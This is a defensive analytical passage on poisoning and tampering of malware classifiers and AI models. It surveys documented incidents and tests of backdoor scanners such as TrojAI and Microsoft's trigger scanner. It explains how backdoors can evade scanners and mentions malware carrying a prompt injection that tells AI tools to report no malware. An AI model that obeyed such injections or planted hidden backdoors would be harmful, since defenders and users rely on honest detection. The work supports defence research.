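Many labels in the shared data behind malware classifiers are wrong or unstable even when no one has tampered with them. In *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020) recorded VirusTotal's verdicts on more than 14,000 files every day for a year. The 65 antivirus engines they compared often gave conflicting verdicts and sometimes changed them. Requiring several engines to flag a file made its label more stable, but a badly chosen minimum number of engines introduced other errors.

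Some engines also gave such similar verdicts that counting them separately would overstate the evidence. If five engines flag a file but three of them rely on the same technology, the five provide only three independent verdicts. The EMBER2024 rules guard against this by counting only unrelated products. Zhu and colleagues also found that reputable engines did not always perform well, and that some engines produced false alarms easily because they didn't analyse files in depth. An attacker who wants a competitor's program labelled as malware could exploit such an engine.

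These ordinary errors make poison harder to notice. The 6,315 malicious files in EMBER2024 that every product missed at first come to about 99 a week over 64 weeks. Even if such misses occurred independently at a constant rate, the weekly number would typically vary by

√99 ≈ 10

in either direction. Suppose an attacker slips the 15 disguised ransomware files from the earlier example into one week's uploads, and antivirus products catch them later. The week's total would rise from about 99 to 114, which is only one and a half times the usual variation. An analyst would see nothing remarkable in the count. Clean-label poison wouldn't change it at all.

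The analyst has a better chance of telling tampering from honest mistakes by looking at what the files have in common. All 15 contain the same obscure font notice, a detail that unrelated mistakes would rarely share. But honest mistakes can also affect groups of similar files. When antivirus products fail to recognise a new malware family, they may miss dozens of its files in the same week.

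## Incidents in which data, models or their software were tampered with

Some of the strange files and labels that reach detectors come from people trying to mislead the detectors, and security companies have reported several such attempts. Attackers have also published fake models and tampered with the software that developers use to build and run AI. Most of the documented harm was to computers. The main exceptions are false alarms that spread among antivirus products, some of which are still disputed.

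### False reports to Gmail's spam filter

Gmail users can correct the spam filter by marking a blocked message as "not spam", and spammers have used the same button to try to corrupt the filter. Between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, they made at least four large-scale attempts by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate. Bursztein (2018), who worked on fighting abuse at Google, describes these attempts in *Attacks against machine learning* and says that some of the most advanced spammer groups try this regularly.

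The spammers were trying to alter labels, since the messages themselves were ordinary spam. A filter that learned from the false reports would have let more spam through to Gmail users. Bursztein charts the attempts but doesn't explain how Google first noticed them.

These were real attacks on a defensive AI tool, reported by the company that the spammers targeted, so the account is good evidence that criminals try to poison such tools. It doesn't show that they succeeded, because Bursztein calls the episodes attempts and reports no rise in spam getting through. Gmail also combined several classifiers with a system that tracks senders' reputations, so false labels might have affected one part without changing the final verdict.

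Bursztein advises developers to limit how much training data any small group of users can supply. Without a limit, spammers who control 10,000 accounts could add 2 million false labels by reporting 200 messages from each. If the filter accepted only five reports per account, they could add only 50,000, and would need 400,000 accounts to reach 2 million. The limit makes the attack more expensive but not impossible. Bursztein notes that similar limits elsewhere have helped to create a black market in accounts.

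Attackers also use reports to get legitimate content blocked. Bursztein reproduces a black-market post about using Google's systems against a competitor.

### Ransomware variants on VirusTotal

In a case that MITRE ATLAS dates to 2020, someone ran a ransomware file through metame, a tool that rewrites a program's code to make it look different. This produced many variants, which reached VirusTotal within a short time. Anyone who collects files from VirusTotal, as many builders of malware classifiers do, could have received them.

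Researchers at the antivirus company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of that ransomware family. They compared the files and identified the batch from the details they shared: the text strings were equivalent, the code was between 74% and 98% similar, and every file had the same compile time (when a program was built).

The variants did not always run, yet they were still classified as the same ransomware. According to a copy of the original case text in Hack Liberty's *added VirusTotal case-study*, most of the files would not run, several vendors began labelling them as ransomware anyway, and the files poisoned the dataset that models use to recognise the ransomware family.

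The last claim matters most, but there is little evidence for it. MITRE ATLAS cites no references for the case and does not compare how a detector performed before and after the files arrived. A classifier trained on broken variants might learn to flag harmless fragments of code, or it might be unaffected. Joyce and colleagues discarded near-duplicates when they built EMBER2024, and a similar step could have removed much of this batch.

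The uploader's motive is also unknown. MITRE ATLAS classes the case as an incident, which implies that it was not a research exercise, but the uploader may only have wanted to learn which variants antivirus products would miss. Bursztein describes black-market services that test malware for this purpose. VirusTotal would be a poor place to test malware discreetly, though, because it shares uploaded files with security companies.

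### Vendors that copied Kaspersky's false verdicts

There is firmer evidence that false labels spread from one antivirus company to others, because one such company, Kaspersky, ran an experiment to show it. Its staff created 20 harmless files, made their own product falsely flag ten of them, and repeatedly uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal. *On the way to better testing*, Kaspersky's account on Securelist, reports that up to 14 other companies' products flagged the ten files after ten days. Kaspersky then announced the result to journalists in Moscow in early 2010 and gave them the files.

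A German computer magazine had already tried this with a single file. It asked Kaspersky to add a false detection for the file and uploaded the file to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged it.

Copying probably does not explain every detection. Kaspersky conceded that some products may have flagged the files because of aggressive heuristics, general rules for spotting suspicious programs. The ten files that Kaspersky did not flag could have helped measure this effect, but Securelist does not report how other products classified them. ESET, a competitor whose product had not flagged the files, pointed out in WeLiveSecurity (2010) that several vendors had detected only one or two of them.

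Kaspersky blamed magazines' antivirus tests for encouraging vendors to follow one another's verdicts. A tester with hundreds of thousands of files could check only some of them and relied partly on other scanners' verdicts for the rest. A product that correctly passed a harmless file could therefore lose marks if its competitors had flagged the file. Kaspersky admitted that its own product had probably followed others too.

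Dr.Web, another Russian antivirus company, reached a similar conclusion. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told Krebs on Security (2015) that the company had sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and told the laboratory they were harmless. Seven products flagged the files. A week later, half of the products flagged them, although Dr.Web had never done so.

These research experiments caused defensive products to give wrong verdicts, but the damage was small because the files were made for the tests and nobody needed them. It is unclear whether any trained model learned the mistake, since a vendor could have copied a verdict by adding a simple rule for that file.

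Copying can defeat EMBER2024's rule that at least five unrelated products must flag a file before it counts as malicious, because unrelated companies can still copy one another. Suppose one product wrongly flags a harmless file and 20 unrelated products then scan it. If each of the 20 flags it with probability p, independently of the rest, the chance that at least four do so is

Σ C(20, k) pᵏ (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 4 to 20,

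where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k products from 20. If the products judge the file for themselves and each makes a mistake 1% of the time, the chance is about 1 in 23,000. If each copies the first verdict 30% of the time, it is 89%. Attackers could exploit the weakness without working at an antivirus company, since Lan, Demetrio and colleagues have demonstrated a way to make engines mislabel harmless Android apps.

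### False alarms in 2012 and the accusation against Kaspersky

Two years after Kaspersky's experiment, someone appears to have caused false alarms in a real attack. Kaspersky Lab (2015) states that in 2012 an unknown party uploaded bad files to VirusTotal, and that several antivirus companies, including Kaspersky, then mistakenly flagged harmless files. ITPro's *Kaspersky allegations* reports that other companies, including AVG and Microsoft, had also noted such a campaign without naming a culprit.

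In August 2015, Reuters reported allegations by two anonymous former Kaspersky employees that over a decade the company had tried to trick competitors' products into classifying harmless files as malicious. iTnews' *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals* names Microsoft, AVG and Avast among the alleged targets, and reports the claim that some products deleted or disabled important files on customers' computers. The former employees also alleged that the company's co-founder, Eugene Kaspersky, ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish smaller rivals that he thought were copying his software.

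The alleged method was more elaborate than the 2010 experiment. According to Krebs on Security's summary of the Reuters story, Kaspersky assigned staff to reverse-engineer competitors' detection software to find out what would make it flag a harmless file.

Kaspersky denied the accusations, calling them "meritless and simply false", and described the 2010 test, with its 20 harmless files, as a one-time experiment that it had made public. Sharov, who runs a competitor, told Krebs on Security that it was not clear to him that Kaspersky would deliberately attack another antivirus firm. He also questioned the timing of the story, which appeared as relations between the United States and Russia were worsening.

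There is reasonable evidence that someone caused false alarms on purpose, because several competing companies reported them, including the accused company. The evidence does not settle who did it, since it consists of two anonymous accounts and a denial from the accused company, which had a strong interest in denying it.

The 2012 episode is the strongest case here of outsiders making defensive products less accurate while customers were using them. The products raised false alarms, but the accounts do not show that they let malware through. It is also unclear from the accounts whether a trained model made the errors or whether vendors had copied verdicts or written bad rules. A vendor that used the same files and verdicts as training data would have passed the errors on to its model.

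### PoisonGPT and the fake OpenAI model

PoisonGPT, which Mithril Security published in 2023, shows how someone could distribute a model with altered weights. The company used the editing technique ROME to change one fact in GPT-J-6B, a public model from the research group EleutherAI. The edited model named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon but answered most other questions normally.

According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Mithril Security uploaded an edited model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", a misspelling of "EleutherAI". Users who misread the name could have mistaken the model for the original. The deception became known because Mithril Security announced it, and Hugging Face then disabled the repository. Mithril Security's *PoisonGPT* argues that screening models with benchmarks would not stop such an upload, because an edited model can still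 pass them.

PoisonGPT was a demonstration and did not involve a defensive tool. It showed that the hub accepted a tampered model under a misleading name. A useful attack on a malware detector would probably be harder, because it would have to cause the right mistakes on many different files, whereas PoisonGPT only had to answer one question wrongly.

In May 2026 an unknown attacker impersonated OpenAI through a Hugging Face repository called "Open-OSS/privacy-filter". The repository copied the description of Privacy Filter, a real OpenAI release, almost word for word, but added an instruction to download the repository and run a script. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), on a Windows computer the script displayed fake training output while it fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden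 window. Further downloads installed a program that stole passwords, browser cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and other files.

Because the command was stored elsewhere, the attacker could change it without editing the repository. A scan of the repository's files could have found the suspicious script but not the program it installed. HiddenLayer discovered the repository on 7 May, when it was among the most popular on the site, and Hugging Face removed it. Six repositories uploaded by another account on 24 April had used the same command address, so the operation had by then been under way for almost two weeks.

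This attack interfered with defensive software, though not by poisoning it. The malware set Microsoft Defender to ignore the file it was about to run, and tried to switch off two Windows features that help security products inspect scripts and record suspicious events. The interference was limited to infected computers, whereas a backdoor in Defender's own model could have affected all of its users.

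HiddenLayer recorded about 244,000 downloads in less than 18 hours. It considers the figure "almost certainly artificially inflated" to make the repository look trustworthy. In support of this view, 657 of the 667 accounts that had "liked" the repository had names that fit one of two automatic patterns, such as a first name and surname followed by three digits. Some of these accounts also followed the account that made the April uploads.

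Even an accurate download count would not give the number of victims, because the download harmed only users who ran the script on Windows. If, for illustration, 1% of the downloads came from separate, real users and one in five of them ran the script on Windows, the attack would have infected about 490 computers. HiddenLayer gives no number of infections, so the true figure could be much higher or lower. The count is better evidence of how the attacker deceived people, because it helped the repository reach first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models, where more users would see it.

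### Malicious code in PyTorch, Amazon Q and LiteLLM

Attackers can also reach AI developers through the software used to build and run models. In December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to PyPI. PyTorch already distributed a package with that name from its own site, for the "nightly" test versions of its toolkit. Python's package installer gave priority to PyPI, so Linux users who installed a nightly version between 25 and 30 December received the malicious package instead.

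PyTorch learned of the problem on 30 December but does not say how. According to its statement, the code collected passwords stored in the computer's settings, the keys used to log in to other machines, and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder. Stable releases of PyTorch were unaffected. The code ran only when a program loaded the Triton component, which PyTorch did not do by default, so some people who installed the package may have had no data stolen. PyTorch gives no download count, but SC Media repeats a figure of more than 2,300 from the news site BleepingComputer.

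The uploader later claimed to have had no malicious intent and to have deleted the data. Nobody had verified this when Wiz's *Malicious PyTorch dependency 'torchtriton' on PyPI* reported it. A researcher could have demonstrated the weakness by recording little more than a computer's name, but the uploader copied private keys, so it is fair to treat the case as an attack whatever the motive. PyTorch's account describes stolen files and does not mention any changed model.

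In July 2025, according to MITRE ATLAS, a GitHub user exploited an access token with excessive permissions to add code to Amazon Q, a coding assistant, and Amazon included the code in an official release four days later. The code was meant to start an AI agent and tell it to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon acknowledged the problem on 23 July and withdrew the release. It found that a syntax error had prevented the code from running. The attack targeted a programming tool and left the underlying model unchanged.

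The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026 began when attackers compromised Trivy, a vulnerability scanner from the company Aqua Security. LiteLLM is a Python library that lets an application use language models from many suppliers, so a security assistant could easily depend on it. Its developers checked each release with Trivy but had not fixed which version to use, so the malicious version ran inside LiteLLM's build system.

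Dholakia and Jaff, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, write in *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) that the Trivy scanner could read the credentials for publishing new releases because it ran in the same environment as the rest of the build process. The attackers used those credentials to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) also attributes the compromise to a credential exposed through Trivy. The malicious versions searched users' computers for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets and sent them to the attackers.

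A developer noticed something was wrong when a computer slowed almost to a halt (InfoQ, 2026). A bug in the malware made it start new processes endlessly, and Trend Micro argues that nobody would have noticed the attack so soon otherwise. The attackers also tried to limit publicity by using a hijacked GitHub account to close the public report of the compromise, according to Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*.

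LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC on 24 March. The security company Integrity360 puts the period at about three hours. InfoQ also gives 40 minutes but counts from when the developer reported the package, which may explain part of the difference. LiteLLM's maintainers advise anyone who installed it between 10:39 and 16:00 to check their systems.

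Estimates of the damage depend heavily on how long the malicious versions were available. Trend Micro reports about 3.4 million downloads of LiteLLM in one day. At a steady rate, that would be about 95,000 in 40 minutes or 426,000 in three hours. Neither figure is a count of victims, because many users request a particular older version and automated systems download the package repeatedly. The official Docker image, a ready-made installation of LiteLLM, was safe because it specified fixed versions of its components. The maintainers publish no estimate of how many people installed the malicious versions.

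LiteLLM was one target in a wider campaign. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the tampering from Trivy on 19 March to Checkmarx's KICS, then to LiteLLM, and on 27 March to the telnyx package. Trivy and KICS are scanners from two security companies, but they rely mainly on databases of known flaws and written rules, so they are not defensive AI tools in the sense used here. Someone who can replace a scanner could also make it overlook flaws, but the maintainers of LiteLLM and PyPI describe only credential theft.

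Stolen credentials could still lead to poisoning later. A thief with the password to a vendor's model store or training data might be able to alter the models or data, and that second intrusion could look like an employee's routine work. Investigators therefore have to check what the credentials gave access to, as well as the computer they were stolen from.

### Why a successful attack might never be reported

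The way people discovered these cases helps explain what the public record may be missing.

| Case | Status | How it came to light | Wrong verdicts by a defensive tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied verdicts, 2010 | Research | Kaspersky announced it | False alarms on test files |
| False alarms, 2012 | Attack; culprit disputed | Products flagged harmless files | False alarms |
| Gmail, 2017–18 | Attack | Google's defenders described it | None reported |
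| VirusTotal variants, 2020 | Tampering; motive unknown | A sudden rise in reports | Broken files labelled ransomware |
| PyTorch, 2022 | Attack; uploader denied malice | PyTorch does not explain | None reported |
| PoisonGPT, 2023 | Research | Its creators announced it | None |
| Amazon Q, 2025 | Attack | Amazon identified it | None reported |
| LiteLLM, 2026 | Attack | The malware froze a computer | None reported |
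| Fake OpenAI model, 2026 | Attack | HiddenLayer found the malware | None, but it told Defender to ignore a file |

All the known wrong verdicts were false alarms about files that could do little or no harm. This may be partly because people notice false alarms more easily than missed malware. Customers are likely to complain when an antivirus product deletes a working program, but they may not find out for months, if at all, that it let malware through.

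Even when someone finds the malware, the vendor may not discover why its product missed it, because detectors often miss new malware and routine accuracy tests may not reveal a backdoor. An analyst would normally add the missed file to the training data with the correct label and release an update. Enough of these corrections might disable the backdoor before anyone realised it existed.

A model is also harder to check than a software package. After the March attack, LiteLLM's maintainers compared earlier releases with the source code they were built from, and any unexplained difference would have been suspicious. A detector trained on poisoned data has no equivalent reference copy. Comparing it with its previous version helps only a little, because every retraining changes the model for legitimate reasons.

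A vendor that finds poisoned data may prefer to keep quiet, because publicity could damage its reputation and reveal to the attacker which files it had identified. In October 2013, the leading antivirus vendors discussed the previous year's false alarms at a private meeting in Berlin, according to Kaspersky Lab. They wanted to compare incidents, work out the motive and agree on a plan. Meeting privately probably made it easier for competitors to share details, but it also kept them from customers and outside researchers.

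All this makes it plausible that a successful attack could stay hidden. It does not make it likely that one has taken place, and a short calculation shows why. Let r be the probability that the public would have heard of a successful poisoning if one had occurred. If none has occurred, there will be no genuine report. By Bayes' rule, the odds after hearing nothing are

new odds = old odds × (1 − r).

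Since r cannot be negative, silence can never raise the odds of an attack. Suppose the initial probability that an attacker has successfully poisoned a particular detector is 10%. If the public would hear of such an attack 90% of the time, silence lowers the probability to 1.1%. If the public would hear of it only 5% of the time, silence lowers it only to 9.5%. Silence is therefore little evidence against an attack when there are good reasons to expect secrecy, but anyone who believes that hidden attacks are common still needs other evidence.

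The opportunity to tamper with a model is also weak evidence that anyone did so. The MITRE ATLAS entry "AI Model Tampering via Supply Chain Attack" describes how Trend Micro's researchers found more than 8,000 poorly secured stores of packaged software on the internet. About 70% of them allowed outsiders to make changes, and the researchers found over 1,000 different AI models in the exposed stores. Despite its title, the entry does not report that anyone altered a model, only that an attacker could have.

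Attackers may also have easier ways to fool a detector, such as evasion and prompt injection, which don't require access to the tool's training data or a wait for its next update. MITRE ATLAS records a 2022 case of evasion in which phishing sites with altered company logos deceived one part of a commercial detector, although other parts still caught them. In 2025, researchers at the security company Check Point found unfinished malware containing a prompt injection, an instruction for AI analysis tools to report that they had found no malware. It did not work on the models the researchers tested.

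Investigators could get direct evidence from a detector's mistakes. Suppose a detector misses several pieces of malware that contain the same meaningless string, and harmless files containing that string entered its training data shortly before the misses began. The vendor could retrain the detector without those files, changing nothing else. If the detector then caught the malware, and removing a similar number of other harmless files made no difference, the vendor would have good evidence that the suspicious files had caused the mistakes. The vendor would still need to find out who uploaded them, because an innocent developer might have used the string in a series of real programs.

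## How well protective measures have worked when tested

Few defenders will have the data to run a retraining experiment like that. Most rely on routine measures before installing a model, while trying it out and after each update. Researchers have tested these measures very unevenly. They have published trials of backdoor scanners for years, but the case for inventories and signatures rests mainly on reasoning about how they work.

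| Measure | Data poisoning | Model tampering | Malicious model file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component inventory | Helps trace affected products | Helps trace affected products | Helps trace affected products |
| Hash and signature | Detects changes to a signed dataset | Detects changes after signing | Detects changes after signing |
| Safe format and file scan | No | No | Yes, with gaps |
| Filtering of training data | Partly | No | No |
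| Backdoor scan | If the poison left a backdoor | If the tampering left a backdoor | No |
| Trial on private data | If visible errors increase | If visible errors increase | No |
| Monitoring after updates | If someone notices the errors | If someone notices the errors | Partly, if the computer's own defences see the code run |

### Inventories, hashes and signatures

A component inventory, often called a bill of materials, lists what a product contains. CycloneDX, an inventory format that OWASP maintains, has fields for models and datasets as well as ordinary software packages. If researchers announce that a public dataset contains poisoned files, a company with good inventories can look up which of its products used it, though the inventories would not have kept the files out. OWASP recommends signing the inventory so that nobody can alter it unnoticed, but describes inventories for AI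 as an emerging area and cites no trial of how much they help.

An inventory can include only what its author knows. Cisco could list Llama 3.1 and the Gemini models that helped prepare its training data. A list of every page in a crawl of more than 4 tebibytes would be of little use to a buyer and would not show which pages contained false information.

Hashes and signatures protect a model on its way from publisher to user. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, publishes a tool that hashes every file in a model's folder, lists the hashes and signs the list with the publisher's private key. The user's copy of the tool recalculates the hashes and checks the signature with the matching public key. Changing a single weight, or one line of a chat template stored in the folder, makes the check fail.

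Checking signatures would stop some of the substitutions that have worked on model hubs. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker exploits the removal of a popular model called WizardLM by publishing a fake under the same name. A user who required the original publisher's signature would reject the fake. But the user has to know whose signature to expect, because whoever controls an account called "EleuterAI", a misspelling of EleutherAI, can validly sign models under that name.

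A valid signature shows who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since, but not whether they were clean when they were signed. Suppose the vendor of the toy malware detector collects the 15 poisoned files on Monday, retrains on Tuesday and signs the new model on Wednesday. By then, the font notice already scores −4 points. Every customer can confirm that the detector is the one the vendor signed, but it still contains the backdoor.

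Signing also fails if the attacker gets the key. The people who compromised LiteLLM stole its publishing credentials from the build system. They would probably have stolen a signing key stored there too. If the key had been on a separate device, they could have uploaded packages but not signed them.

### Safe formats and file scanners

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes ordinary malware scanning as part of the first line of defence against malicious code in model files. A buyer can also remove most of this danger by accepting only safetensors files and refusing any accompanying scripts.

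File scanners are a weaker defence than a safe format because people keep finding ways past them, as the test uploads with "bypass" in their names suggest. They also flag far more harmless models than malicious ones. Anyone who has to open a file in a risky format can limit the damage by loading it on an isolated machine with no network access or stored passwords, then converting the weights to a safer format.

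### Filtering of training data

Only the organisation that trains a model can filter its training data, so a buyer has to rely on the vendor for this. In the malware experiments by Severi and colleagues, the filters struggled with blended triggers, and even the best one discarded some harmless files. A vendor would lose harmless files this way at every retraining, even if nobody had attacked it, and they would probably include some of the unusual legitimate software that the vendor most needs in its training data to avoid false alarms.

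Limiting how much training data any one source can contribute doesn't require defenders to recognise which samples are poisoned. Google's defenders recommended this after spammers tried to corrupt Gmail's filter. Voting among models trained on separate data goes further, with a proof that it resists poisoning, but the proof covers only a small number of poisoned samples.

### How a scanner reconstructs a trigger

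Backdoor scanners examine a finished model. The most extensive tests of them come from TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. Competing teams wrote detection software, and NIST ran it on models that the teams had not seen, some clean and some with backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches.

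Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights without running the model. The software calculates figures such as the average, spread and largest values of each layer's weights, then passes them to a classifier trained on clean and backdoored models. This is fast, but the buyer of a single commercial detector rarely has a collection of such models for training the classifier.

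Trigger reconstruction, also called trigger inversion, works backwards from the wrong answer. The scanner takes ordinary inputs and searches for one small change that makes the model give the same chosen answer to nearly all of them. In simplified form, it looks for the change δ that gives

the minimum of: average of L(f(x + δ), t) + λ × size of δ.

Here x is an ordinary input, f is the model and t is the answer under suspicion, such as "harmless". L measures how far the model's output is from t, and λ sets the penalty for large changes. If an unusually small change δ makes the model output t on most inputs, the scanner flags the model. A program has to remain valid after the change, so a scanner for malware detectors should search only among changes that an attacker could make.

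On the poisoned toy detector, this search would soon find the font notice, which lowers the ransomware's score from +3 points to −1. On the clean version the notice scores 0, so the scanner would have to look for a different string. But suppose a string from a popular accounting program appears in 16 harmless training files and one malicious one. It also scores log₂(1 ÷ 16) = −4, so the scanner would flag the detector even though nobody planted the string.

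Reese and colleagues call such accidental weaknesses "natural Trojans" and found that they caused false alarms throughout the programme. Their example is an image classifier that learns to associate cows with grass. The online essay *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* makes a similar point about language models, noting that the phrase "Respond Spanish:" reliably changes a model's output, much as a trigger does, yet nobody would call it an attack. Scanners have found backdoors without knowing the attacker's objective, so the essay goes too far in concluding that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without that knowledge. But its argument does explain why a person needs to judge whether what a scanner flags is harmful.

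An accidental weakness in a malware detector is worth fixing because an attacker who finds it can use it to evade detection, but it isn't evidence of tampering by a supplier.

### TrojAI's results on security models

TrojAI included several rounds on security models, three of which tested models that classified PDF files, Android apps and network traffic. The organisers planted the backdoors by clean-label poisoning and chose the triggers with SHAP, much as Severi and colleagues had done. They also restricted the triggers to features an attacker could edit in practice, such as an Android app's list of permissions or the contents of a network packet.

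The results below are AUC scores, the ranking measure Yang, Chen and colleagues also used for MNTD. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a perfect scanner scores 1.

| Backdoored model | Weight analysis | Trigger reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| PDF malware classifier | 0.99 | No result listed |
| Android malware classifier | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Botnet traffic detector | 0.72 | 0.71 |

A scanner's detection rate depends partly on how many false alarms the user will accept, so it can't be read directly from the AUC. It can be roughly estimated by assuming that the suspicion scores of clean and backdoored models follow bell curves of equal width. If the user accepts false alarms on 2% of clean models, a scanner with an AUC of 0.99 would then catch about 89% of backdoored models, and one with an AUC of 0.71 only about 10%. By this estimate, the scanners did well on the malware classifiers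 but were nearly useless on the traffic detectors.

Weight analysis was also overconfident about the traffic detectors. TrojAI scored each scanner's probabilities by cross-entropy, where lower is better. Weight analysis scored 0.97, which is worse than the 0.69 (−ln 0.5) that a scanner would get by answering "50%" for every model.

Model size may explain part of the difference. The PDF classifiers had two to seven layers, while the traffic detectors used much deeper networks designed for images. Reese and colleagues report that weight analysis generally gets worse as models grow, because a large model leaves more room to hide a backdoor. They also warn that other factors change with size, and here the data and task differed too. All the models in these rounds were neural networks, so the results don't apply to detectors built from decision trees, such as the LightGBM classifier trained on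 EMBER2024.

In a 2024 round on detecting backdoors in language models, the best entry from each of four teams scored a perfect AUC of 1.0 on models whose backdoors worked more than 95% of the time. The organisers then ran the same four entries on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, and the worst entry did about as well as guessing. In an earlier round on question-answering models, weaker backdoors typically lowered AUC by less than 0.05.

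An attacker might therefore avoid detection by settling for a backdoor that works only some of the time. Such a backdoor would be more useful against a coding agent than against a triage assistant, which would have to dismiss every alert for the attack to succeed.

Scanners also overfitted to the models their developers had practised on. A scanner that did well in one round often did badly on another round's models, and adapting scanners from images to text took the teams considerable work. Combining scanners from different teams worked better than combining several from the same team. The programme did little testing of the kinds of models that security assistants increasingly use. Reese and colleagues list language models with more than seven billion weights, reasoning models and agents among the gaps.

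Removing a backdoor proved harder than finding one. TrojAI scored each repair by

fidelity = (S₀ − S₁) ÷ S₀ × A₁ ÷ A₀,

where S₀ and S₁ are the attack success rates before and after the repair, and A₀ and A₁ are the model's scores on ordinary tasks. A perfect repair scores 1. On image classifiers, one method scored above 0.9, partly by correcting the model's internal signals whenever an input looked suspicious. On language models, the best score on the leaderboard that the report reproduces was 0.52. A repair that cut the attack success rate from 100% to 40% and preserved 87% of the model's ability would score about that. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem, so a buyer who finds a backdoor should replace the model if possible.

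### Microsoft's scanner for language models

Triggers are hard to reconstruct in language models because so many are possible. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token triggers, and the wrong answer that the trigger produces is also unknown. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that shortens the search by extracting training data from the model.

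The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message. Without a message to respond to, a model often reproduces examples from its fine-tuning, and backdoored models tend to reproduce the poisoned examples most accurately. The scanner collects 510 outputs under different settings, groups the similar ones and picks out strings that recur in the largest group.

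It then places fragments of these strings in front of simple questions and looks for three signs of a trigger. One is that the model processes the fragment almost separately from the question. Another is that the output differs sharply from the model's usual answer. The last is a fall in entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the output is:

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the probability of each possible next token. If eight tokens are equally likely, H is 3 bits. If a trigger gives one token a probability of 99% and another the remaining 1%, H falls to about 0.08 bits.

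Finally, the scanner compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten best candidate triggers. It can work without the exact trigger because backdoors often respond to part of one. In the smallest model tested, a single trigger token activated the backdoor about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. They had made 45 of the models themselves.

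| Models | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor that repeats a fixed phrase | 41 | 36 (88%) |
| Backdoor that writes insecure code | 6 | 5 (83%) |
| Clean | 13 | 0 |

These are good results for a scanner that is not given the trigger, though the samples are small. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21% at 95% confidence. The team also ran two competing scanners on some of the fixed-phrase models. BAIT found 43% to 92% of the backdoors in the three model families where it finished within 24 hours, and ICLScan found 0% to 67% across four families. Microsoft's scanner found more in every family, although its makers chose the models and ran the comparison.

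The scanner depends less on knowing the attacker's aim than earlier ones did, but it still depends on it to some extent. Its final step used one score for repeated phrases and another for insecure code. To find a backdoor that makes an assistant close alerts, someone would need to add a score for wrongly closed alerts.

Microsoft also says the scanner needs the model's files, so a customer can't use it on a service that runs on the vendor's servers. It says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response and may miss some other kinds of backdoor, and it recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train a model to ignore near-misses of the trigger, and that their work focused on fixed triggers. The trigger in Mada's experiment was instead the fact that code came from the Linux kernel, which no single string captures.

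An outside test supports the concern that scanners relying on leaked training examples can have almost nothing to search. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. When they tried to make the model reproduce its poisoned training data, only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor.

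Their own method compares the suspect with a second model that they assume is clean. They train the clean model to imitate the suspect's internal signals on around 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, the clean model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The method then scores each new prompt by

difference = Σ |h(clean) − h(suspect)|,

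where h is the list of internal signals at one layer and the sum runs over all layers. High scores suggest topics for an investigator to examine.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested this method on eight planted backdoors, using the same 5,180 test prompts each time. They graded how well it placed relevant topics among its top ten, with a perfect ranking scoring 1. It scored between 0.30 and 0.80, compared with about 0.02 for a random order. An investigator would therefore often get a useful hint, but not a firm conclusion, and only if some test prompts came close to the trigger. The team had added a few such prompts by hand, reasonably assuming that any large collection would contain them.

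Methods for finding backdoor triggers based on meaning are still at an early stage. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* recovered conditions such as "the year is 2028" from toy models, but its methods failed in more realistic settings. Some backdoors are provably undetectable by any efficient test, though nobody has shown a practical one in the kind of model that security assistants use.

### Why most alarms would be false

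Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms when backdoors are rare. Suppose a model hub scans 10,000 models, of which 10 have backdoors. The scanner catches 90% of the backdoored models and wrongly flags 2% of the clean ones. It finds 9 of the 10 and also flags about 200 of the 9,990 clean models, for a total of about 209 alarms. The share of alarms that are right is

(b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f) = 0.0009 ÷ 0.02088 ≈ 4.3%,

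where b is the share of models with backdoors (0.001), d is the detection rate (0.9) and f is the false alarm rate (0.02).

A second scanner with the same error rates changes the picture if its mistakes are independent of the first one's.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Alarms | Correct | Backdoors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scanner flags the model | 209 | 9 | 1 |
| Both scanners flag it | 12 | 8 | 2 |
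| Either scanner flags it | 406 | 10 | Almost none |
| Both flag it, but the second repeats half of the first's false alarms | 108 | 8 | 2 |

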